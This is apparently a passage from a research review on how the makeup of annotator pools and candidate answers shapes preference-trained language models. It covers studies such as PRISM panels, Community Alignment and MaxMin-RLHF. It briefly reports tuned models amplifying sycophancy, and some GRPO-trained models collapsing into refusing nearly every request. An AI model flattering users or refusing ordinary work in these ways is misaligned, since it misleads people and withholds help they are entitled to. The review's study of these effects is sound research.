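Some loss of variety may also be harmless. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base version of Llama 2 with the chat version, which had been through preference training. On 434 controversial questions, the chat version's answers to the same question shared more words, with an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base version. They were also longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37, and more of them presented both sides. The content that appeared only in the base version's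 answers tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent loss came from removing poor answers and combining several good ones into one. In the terms used earlier, the model had become less distributional and more Overton pluralist.

Lake and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully explain the sameness that Jiang and colleagues found. A model can combine both sides of an argument in one answer, but it can't write a good poem by combining fifty metaphors. Lake and colleagues studied questions, advice and suggestions, mostly with a small 2023 model. They used GPT-4 to judge which missing content was helpful, and if its training had biased it toward the usual kind of answer, it might have undervalued unusual ones.

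Lake and colleagues also got the base model to write much like the chat version by giving it examples and hints, without changing its parameters. Preference training seemed to select from what the model could already do instead of adding to it. If that is generally true, new annotators can change which ideas a model produces but will rarely give it ideas it lacked.

Jain and colleagues similarly got more varied answers by asking models for several responses that differed in creative elements such as tone, theme and point of view. For the metaphor about time, this increased the spread of answers by 1.6 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 times for Claude 4 Sonnet. The models therefore hadn't lost this variety, and better instructions could bring it out without recruiting new annotators.

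### Has anyone tested the claim directly?

The most direct test would be to train one copy of a language model on judgments from a narrow pool and another on the same number from a diverse pool, then compare the two on general benchmarks. A search found no such experiment, though one may exist. González Barman and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which developers would slightly over-represent marginalised groups to see how much the model's answers change.

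The closest experiment found, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained simulated robots using people's choices between short recordings of movement. It compared three existing kinds of reward model with one that combined four specialised scorers. Robots trained with the combined model did best on average in each of three sets of tasks, though not on every task.

This suggests that how a developer trains on conflicting judgments can affect capability, but not that a more varied pool helps. The researchers also retrained the reward models on groups of 10, 25, 50 and 100 people drawn from a larger pool, but this varied the number of people, not their backgrounds. Judging whether a robot walks without falling is also close to a task with a right answer, so much of the disagreement may have been error. The four-scorer model didn't keep different people's preferences separate either.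 It weighted the scorers based on the recording, with no information about who had judged it, and gave each recording one score.

Better information about annotators can help. González Barman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodriguez, in which reinforcement learning became more accurate and robust with feedback from several trainers of varying skill. The method allowed for some trainers being unreliable. That study also concerned differences in skill, so neither experiment shows whether a language model becomes more capable when its annotators differ in background or values.

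## What happens when models are trained on differently composed pools?

Researchers first looked for the influence of annotators in finished models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions covered subjects such as guns, science and relationships. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it in each of 60 demographic groups. They then scored how closely each model matched each group, with 1 meaning that the two distributions of answers were identical. The score drops more when a model favours answers far from the group's on the response scale than when it favours neighbouring ones.

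| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on human feedback) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched every group in the table less well than the base model did. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's tuned models had shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthier Americans, but this one leaned towards liberals and high earners only in the sense that its match with them fell least. One reason for the general decline is that the model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people in any group disagree with one another.

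The shift partly fits what OpenAI had published about InstructGPT's annotators, who were mostly young and had degrees. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against attributing the shift to those annotators, because OpenAI had not released the data or described the annotators behind the models it sold. Few of the InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey were American, and the published answers don't cover income or politics. Base models, which no annotator had influenced, also matched people over 65 poorly. AI21's tuned model still resembled a base model, so human feedback doesn't always produce the shift.

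A reward model's values also depend on the pretrained model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the version built on Google's Gemma rated variations of "Love" highest, while the version built on Meta's Llama rated "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training and then stopped closing, and it took about 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of it. Two companies could therefore hire the same annotators and still produce reward models that favour different values.

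Later studies of finished models have the same limitation. When *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated the Pew test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, but OpenAI hasn't released a base version for comparison. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three open models that have both base and tuned versions. The models answered 59 economic questions in their own words, as if they were survey participants. To match the public, 25–27% of the base models' answers would have had to change, compared with 37–46% of the tuned models'. Spreading answers evenly over the four options would have required changing 27%, so the base models were little better than an even spread on this measure, but they were clearly better on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

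Two of the three tuned models did better than their base versions when prompted to estimate the public's answers directly. Tuning had made the models' own answers less varied without removing the information they had learned about public opinion. But tuning had changed the example answers, the training method and the annotators all at once.

### Training on one group at a time

An experiment can separate these influences by training models that differ only in who judged the answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated a model's answers to five prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Every group judged answers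 drawn from the same collection of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, so differences between groups don't reflect what people chose to ask, as they might in PRISM.

All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Prompts and answers like these are good for provoking disagreement, but the results may not carry over to requests for recipes or code.

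The group differences are smaller than the published percentages suggest, because those percentages compare odds. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. At that difference in odds, if half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% above liberals', so if half of liberals gave one, 56% of conservatives would. Black participants' odds were 44% above White participants', which would mean 59% compared with 50%. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

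Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the answers from 0 to 100. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

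This is good evidence that the annotators' group can change what a model writes, even when the training and the kinds of prompt are the same, but much weaker evidence about which group makes a model better. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard of emotional awareness. Black participants had rated the original answers differently from White participants, and might also have disagreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores for the new ones. The researchers checked the scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they didn't ask members of each group to judge the models trained on that group's ratings.

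The experiment also provides a little evidence about correctness. The researchers tested every model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Individual models gained or lost up to 4.5 points, but each of the six groups' average score across the seven models stayed within one point of the original models' average. The average for models trained on everyone's ratings did too, although those models had more training data. Ali and colleagues included MMLU only as a check on general ability, and toxicity ratings are unlikely to teach a model much science.

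### Why did keeping every rating help?

An average of about three participants rated each answer for toxicity, and they disagreed on 85% of the answers. The researchers tested five ways of turning these ratings into training data.

| Method | Ratings used | Fall in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three per answer | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings and round | One per answer | 22.9 |
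| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | One per answer | 15.8 |
| Use one person's rating | One per answer | 14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | One each for about 15% of answers | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Keeping every rating also supplied about three times as much data, but that explains little of the 53%, because averaging performed almost as well and leaves only one rating per answer, as majority voting does.

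Preserving disagreement doesn't explain it either, since an average removes disagreement. Majority voting probably did badly because it discards information when three people use a five-point scale. If they give ratings of 1, 4 and 5, no rating has a majority, so majority voting picks one of the three at random. The average, 3.3, uses all three ratings. Majority voting did only slightly better than taking a single person's rating, which fits this explanation. The poor result for unanimous answers may be largely due to how few there were.

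The results for the other design choices need similar care. Training on the original five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 when the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no. This 4.4-point difference is about as large as the differences between groups, although it sounds much larger when expressed as a 22% advantage. The conversion also discarded every neutral rating, so the change of scale may not explain the whole difference.

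The choice of training method mattered more. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers with one another, reduced it by 2.0. Emotional awareness rose by 8.4 points with DPO and 2.9 with GRPO. The researchers compared only one setup of each method, so the results don't establish that DPO is better in general. But a developer who changed the annotators and the training method together could easily credit the wrong change for the results.

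### A panel drawn by lot

Ali and colleagues compared single groups, but a developer would normally want a mixed pool. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to make a mixed pool representative after its members had given their judgments. They borrowed sortition, or selection by lot, from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers use it to choose a panel that resembles the public from a pool of volunteers.

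Their pool was the 1,394 PRISM participants who supplied usable preferences. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age from American population figures. A panel could miss each target share by up to a tenth of that share, and the largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members. Many panels would have qualified, so the researchers used an algorithm called LEXIMIN to design a lottery among them. It makes the smallest chance any participant has of being selected as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Two people with the same seven attributes get the same chance.

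From this lottery came two ways of training:

- **Hard panel.** The researchers draw one panel and train only on its members' preferences, giving each member equal weight.
- **Soft panel.** They keep everyone's preferences but weight each person by the chance of being drawn. Someone who appears in three of ten equally likely panels gets a weight of 0.3.

The two are closely related. Let L_i be the average training loss on person i's preference pairs and π_i that person's chance of selection. A hard panel's loss is the average of L_i over its 145 members. Person i is a member in a fraction π_i of draws, so the average loss over all possible draws is

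(1/145) × (π_1 L_1 + π_2 L_2 + … + π_n L_n),

which is exactly the soft panel's loss. Soft weighting is what one would get by averaging the objective over every panel the lottery could produce.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama base models of three sizes on the hard panel, the soft panel, the full PRISM pool and PRISM's own representative US sample. They evaluated the models against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of American adults had written and voted on for Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the answers of the four trained models and the base model without DPO. It ranked the answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. The table shows how many of the other four models each one beat on average, so 2 is the middle score.

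| Training data | People | Preference pairs | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full PRISM pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The models ranked in the same order at every size. In direct comparisons between the 8B models, the hard panel's model beat the full pool's 62% of the time, and the soft panel's beat it 52% of the time. By this measure, training on a tenth of the data produced a better model than training on all of it.

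### Representative, or just American?

Sana and colleagues see the results as support for building representativeness into training. But the two best models learned from people chosen to resemble Americans, while the full pool was international, and the test used principles that Americans wrote. A model trained on a panel matched to Kenya's population might have scored worse on this test but served Kenyans better.

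Matching the yardstick can't fully explain the results, though. Only 56 of the hard panel's 145 members were in the US part of PRISM, yet the panel beat the all-American sample. The panel's quotas covered religion, education, marital status and employment, while the US sample matched the census only on age, gender and ethnicity. The extra quotas may have brought the panel closer to the people who wrote the principles, or this particular panel may have done better by chance.

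The soft panel's result suggests that luck, or something else about the hard panel, was important. If representativeness caused the improvement, soft weighting should have captured most of it, because it averages over all the panels that could have been drawn. But for the 8B model, the hard panel scored 0.53 above the full pool and the soft panel only 0.08 above. Training isn't a simple average, so the two panels could differ somewhat even if only representativeness mattered, but that would hardly explain a nearly sevenfold difference. Even the 0.08 may have another source, because soft weighting, unlike training on the full pool, stopped people who had supplied many pairs from counting for more.

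Dataset size is an alternative explanation, since the two smallest datasets produced the two best models. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so each of the hard panel's pairs was used about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool. The smaller datasets changed the 8B model's parameters more, so the researchers retrained those versions for fewer steps until the changes were about equal. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. This check helps, but each of the hard panel's pairs was still used about 12 times. Sana and colleagues didn't train a model on data from 145 people picked at random, which would have shown how much of the gain came from using a small group.

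They also drew only one panel, and a second could have produced a quite different model. Their narrow confidence intervals reflect only which rankings happened to enter the calculation. Six methods of combining the rankings gave broadly the same order, but all six used the same 15,000 rankings, so they aren't separate confirmations.

The other weak point is that GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, and no people checked the results. Its rankings were consistent when repeated, though, and only slightly favoured longer answers. The voting rule behind the principles had also favoured uncontroversial ones, so a model could score well by writing clearer answers without moving closer to American opinion on the questions that divide Americans.

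### Changing the mix in steps

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix more tightly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by using no live annotators. They took Pew questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans. They reworded each training question 25 times and built 11 datasets, in which the share of examples giving one group's majority answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset, using five methods. One used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and the others added DPO, GRPO or both.

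On questions the training data covered, all five methods exaggerated the imbalance: a model trained mostly on one group's answers sided with that group even more often than the data did. This is the kind of amplification that earlier sections derived from the mathematics of tuning, now observed in actual models. The effect remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities. Counting only the most likely answer could have produced it artificially, by turning every 70–30 split into 100–0. On questions the training data didn't cover, changing the mix had a smaller effect, mostly between 30% and 70%. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

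The order of training stages also affected how easily a skew could be undone. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama models different degrees of preference for Democratic or Republican answers, then trained them again on new mixes. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset removed the preference, however strong, but DPO on a balanced dataset left it almost unchanged. DPO removed the strongest preferences only when a clear majority of the new data came from the other side. In some sequences that included GRPO, no mix removed a strong preference. A developer who recruits a balanced pool for the last stage may therefore see little change, because the model still reflects the people who supplied the earlier data.

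The annotator pools were simulated, and every simulated Democrat gave the majority Democratic answer, while real Democrats often disagree with each other. The models also chose from a list of options instead of writing replies. The experiment shows what happens when the proportions of two unanimous groups change. In real pools, most disagreement is within groups, so changing the demographic mix would usually change the training data much less.

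### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

An experiment to isolate the annotators' effect would train every model from the same base model, since Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model alone can change which values a reward model favours. All annotators would judge the same answers to the same prompts. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so when Sana and colleagues changed the panel, they also changed the prompts the model learned from. The pools would need equal numbers of people and of judgments per person, and the researchers would have to use the same training method, number of steps and way of combining conflicting judgments for every model.

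The pools should include a narrow one, a representative one and one drawn at random from everyone available. Researchers should recruit or draw each one several times, because a pool of 145 people can be unusual by chance. Even if a quota panel had no real advantage, it would come first one time in 20 when compared with 19 random panels of the same size.

People who took no part in training should then judge the models without knowing which is which, with enough people from each group to report each group's judgments separately. Judging the models by two countries' standards would help to separate the effect of representativeness from that of national fit. If American and Kenyan panels each produced the better model for their own public, the benefit would come from matching the users. If panels with quotas did better than random ones by both countries' standards, representativeness would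 have a more general benefit. Tests with right answers should measure correctness separately.

Researchers could do part of this without collecting new judgments. PRISM is public, and its 1,394 usable participants are enough to draw 20 panels with quotas and 20 without, each of 145 people. Training a small model on each panel would show how much of the hard panel's lead remains when the panels are redrawn.

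## Do the answers shown to annotators limit what a diverse pool can teach?

Redrawing the PRISM panels would change whose judgments a model learns from, but every panel would still be judging answers that existing models wrote. If those answers are too alike, new annotators can't help much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer secular advice, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If a developer samples four answers from a model and all four are secular, a devout annotator still has to pick one. The dataset then records a preference for, say, the warmest secular answer, even if every annotator in the pool is devout.

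Suppose that how much a person likes an answer depends on how religious it is and how warm it is. The gap between that person's scores for answers A and B is then

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (difference in religiousness) + w₂ × (difference in warmth),

where w₁ and w₂ are the person's own weights. If A and B are equally secular, the first term is zero whatever w₁ is. Someone with a weight of 5 on religion and someone with a weight of −5 make the same choices, and more comparisons of this kind will never tell them apart. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning a population's preferences, assumes that developers can find a pair of answers that differ in whatever direction they need. In practice, somebody has to produce those pairs.

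### What people chose in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, compared the values people choose with the values models express. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family and authority. Secular-rational values stress reason and openness to social change.
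- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first. Self-expression values put more weight on autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and picked one of four answers. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. For the other three, the researchers asked Llama for answers reflecting different values, then selected one from each end of a dimension of values and one balanced answer. About 70% of the prompts used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

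A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a choice from the opposite end as 0. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores on it. Positions varied widely within every country, but their distributions looked similar across the five countries.

The researchers then had 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer the same prompts in their own words. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

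The main analysis leaves out every occasion on which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, so it doesn't show that the other 59% of people disliked the models' answers. Americans chose the ordinary answer 61% of the time. People in India chose it least often, at 35%, which is still more than the 25% each answer would receive if all four were equally popular. When the researchers included these choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

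Leaving those choices out also means each person's score depends on very few answers. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, a typical American would have had about three choices left on each. Someone who picks at random three times can easily look strongly traditional or secular. If the models' lowest scores were about 0.5 on both dimensions, roughly 40% of people choosing at random would fall within the models' range, which is almost exactly the reported figure. People probably weren't choosing at random, but the researchers don't report asking anyone the same question twice, so it is hard to know how much of the variation was stable. The evidence that the models resemble one another is stronger, because each model's score averages many more answers.

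### Why higher temperature doesn't help

Annotators usually see at most four answers, so the researchers measured how often a set of four included at least one answer expressing a given value. When they sampled the answers separately, on average, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer.

If each answer has the same chance p of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one traditional answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Coverage of 15% implies that p is about 4%, so a developer would need 23 separate answers to raise coverage to 60%. The number needed could be much higher, because some prompts may almost never produce a traditional answer.

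Developers often try to get more varied answers by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. But this can change the wording without changing the advice, such as from "take your time" to "go at your own pace". Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, between zero and one, higher temperatures didn't consistently widen the range of values expressed in the answers. At a temperature of one, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, and all four answers began "Of course!"

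The researchers instead asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" in a single reply. The model writes each answer after the previous ones, so it can make each new answer different from those before it. This is called negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers about grief were religious. Four separate samples would include no religious answer 32% of the time, but four answers written together could include exactly one every time.

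With this method, coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither. GPT-4o's answers about procrastination now included a suggestion to work for just five minutes and a remark that life isn't all about productivity. The models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

### Can a model learn from the more varied answers?

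To test whether the new answers improved training, the researchers used about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate responses: separate samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers Llama wrote using negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o stood in for the annotators and picked whichever answer best expressed a chosen value, such as traditional values. This simulates a pool in which everyone holds that value and applies it consistently.

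The researchers then adapted two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. The simplest put ten preferred answers in the prompt as examples. The second was supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and the other two added DPO or GRPO after this fine-tuning. GPT-4o compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table averages the win rates across the four values and both models.

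| Method | Separate answers from one model | Separate answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

The negatively correlated answers from one model did better than the separate answers from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. With DPO, for example, the smaller model's win rate for traditional values was 49% after training on separate answers from one model, 56% with those from 21 models and 81% with the negatively correlated ones. The exception was the smaller model with examples of survival values in its prompt, whose win rate was 43% with the negatively correlated answers and 49% with PRISM's original answers from the 21 models.

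When all four candidates expressed a value equally, GPT-4o's preferences tied and the program chose a winner arbitrarily. The resulting preference pairs contained no information about the value, which helps explain the poor results in the first two columns.

The GRPO results are harder to interpret than the DPO results because the researchers used different values of the penalty β, which was the same for almost every DPO model. Some GRPO models trained on separately sampled answers collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers raised the penalty, in one case to eight times the value used for models trained on negatively correlated answers. A higher penalty would also have limited how much those models could learn.

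GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. This is mainly a problem for the high win rates in the last column, because a model could win by exaggerating a value in a way that people who hold it would dislike. It isn't a serious problem for the finding that separate answers teach little, because even if GPT-4o has an odd idea of traditional values, the models failed to learn that idea from those answers. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two dimensions, so the method might work less well for other differences in taste.

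### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For each comparison, an annotator picked a favourite from four answers written by Llama 3.3. At the start of a conversation, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling.

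About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how they disagree. But the shared prompts avoid politics, health and human rights, and so leave out many of the subjects on which values clash. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts.

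The project also shows how hard it is to recruit a representative pool, even at $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and reviewers needed to read the annotators' explanations. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education.

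### Real variety or caricature?

A model asked for diverse values may write what it has learned to associate with a type of person, which isn't necessarily what such a person wants to read. One of Llama's answers about procrastination began "As someone who values productivity". A model steered towards secular-rational values twice called itself "a critical thinker" in an answer about organic food. For Community Alignment, the researchers told Llama to leave out openings such as "As a X", but an answer can still be stereotyped without one.

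Other researchers have begun using the dataset, for example in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), but none seems to have repeated the survey or the training experiment. The closest check is *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which shares one author with the original study. The researchers used a program to find the main differences between paired answers, then tested which ones predicted people's choices. PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused to answer. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Annotators in both projects were told to discuss something related to their values, so this contrast probably comes from how the answers were produced.

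The follow-up study showed that a model can still learn something from PRISM's answers. But Kirk and colleagues warn that tuning on them also amplified traits such as sycophancy, which may appeal to people in a short test without serving them well over time.

Annotators didn't always welcome the added variety in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, after controlling for length. Perhaps Llama often brought up the environment unprompted. Someone who cares about climate change may still not want to read about it when asking for a restaurant, and a reward model trained on their choices could treat that annoyance as opposition to environmental values. Developers could reduce this risk by asking people who hold a value whether the answers express it well before training on them.

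Community Alignment may discourage flattery better than some other preference datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared pairs of answers in which one agreed more with the user than the other. People preferred the more agreeable answer about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena. The researchers suggest that representative pools and more diverse answers may help, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

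It is less clear whether Community Alignment helps models learn how people differ. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions by giving each annotator separate weights for subjective features of the answers. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from a different method, which divides each person's preferences into a shared part and a personal part. For 200 English-language annotators in Community Alignment, the shared part correctly predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for an existing reward model. Adding the personal parts changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

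The method detected strong artificial preferences that the researchers planted in PRISM's data, so it can find some personal differences. But real differences may be weaker, or the existing reward model that supplied the method's representations of the answers may not have captured them. More varied answers let people reveal different preferences, but a training method still has to learn them.

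## How can training keep differences that averaging removes?

Even when the annotators and the answers they judge are varied, standard training gives each answer one score and then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely. Researchers have tried four main alternatives: training for whichever group is worst off, learning what each person prefers, combining several models, and training one model to present several views in the same answer.

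### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the average score with the score of the least satisfied group. They look for the model that maximises

min_u [average of r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_u is the reward model for group u and min_u picks out the group with the lowest average. Nobody has to label the groups in advance, because training finds them from people's choices:

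1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The program assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on its own annotators' choices, then reassigns the annotators, and continues until the groups settle.
4. Reinforcement learning begins. At every step, the program finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the language model to raise it.

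The dataset must record which choices came from the same annotator, but it needs no information about age, gender or politics.

In the example of car-free streets, group 1 gains 2 from answer A and group 2 gains 4 from answer B, if each group's less-liked answer counts as zero. A model that gives A with probability p gives group 1 an average of 2p and group 2 an average of 4(1 − p). Max–min makes the lower of these averages as high as possible, which happens when they are equal, at p = 2/3, and each group gets 4/3. Standard training with β = 0.1 gave A 81% of the time, which leaves group 2 with 0.76. Always giving B would produce a higher average across the pool than max–min does, 1.6, but group 1 would get nothing. The max–min result doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so it would be the same if group 2 made up 1% of the pool.

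In the largest experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with conflicting preferences. After four rounds, the program had sorted every annotator into the correct group. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten A annotators for each B | 55.0% | 45.4% |
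| One reward model, equal numbers | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The balanced pool in the second row is the fairer comparison, because Chakraborty and colleagues also describe a balanced pool for their own method, although they emphasise the improvement over the unbalanced one. Compared with the balanced pool, max–min gained about four points for one group and one for the other, on a test of only 50 prompts. Balancing the pool accounted for most of the improvement in group B's result.

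### Can scores be compared between people?

The figure of two thirds depends on group 1's 2 and group 2's 4 being measured on the same scale. Shirali and colleagues' objection to worst-off rules applies here, because choices don't reveal the level of anyone's scores. If we add 1 to both of group 1's scores, the group gets 1 + 2p, and the rule gives A only half the time. If we add 4, the rule always gives B. Separately trained reward models have no common zero, so an accident of training could determine which group looks worst off.

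Another problem is that max–min favours groups that seem to gain less from getting what they prefer. If group 2's gap were 8 instead of 4, the rule would give B only 20% of the time, because each B would do the group more good. If its members chose less consistently, so that their gap looked like 1, they would get B two thirds of the time.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) had a related problem when they learned separate scores for different people, because the scales varied enormously from one person to another. They replaced each score with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to the others, which always lies between 0 and 1. This made training more stable, but it wouldn't fix max–min in our example. With two answers, both groups get exactly 0.5 when the model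 gives each answer half the time, so max–min would choose that even split however strongly either group felt.

Gains and losses can sometimes be compared between people. In the college admissions chatbot example, most people would agree that missing out on financial aid is worse than reading an irrelevant sentence about it. But that judgment comes from outside the preference data, so a developer that uses max–min should explain how it put the groups on one scale.

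A strict minimum also ignores every group except the lowest-scoring one at each step. If that group disliked every possible answer equally, training would not improve the model for anyone else. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) softens the rule. It keeps a running average, h, of each group's past scores and gives the group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1). Two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 12% and 88%, where max–min would use 0% and 100%. When the groups' averages are nearly equal, the method approximates a plain average.

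They tested APPA by having small models estimate how people would answer survey questions. A group's score measured how closely the model's estimate matched that group's opinions. APPA raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. On questions from Pew's global surveys, APPA also gave the worst-off group a higher score than the strict minimum did with all three models tested, which suggests that ignoring the other groups is a poor way to train. But on one set of American questions, the smallest model had a higher average score with the strict minimum (0.823) than with APPA (0.780).

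Another model predicted the groups' opinions in this test, and Srewa and colleagues have not yet tried the method on longer written answers. Equal scores between 0 and 1 also don't mean that two groups are equally satisfied, because the scores measure only how close the model is to each group's survey answers.

### Learning what each person prefers

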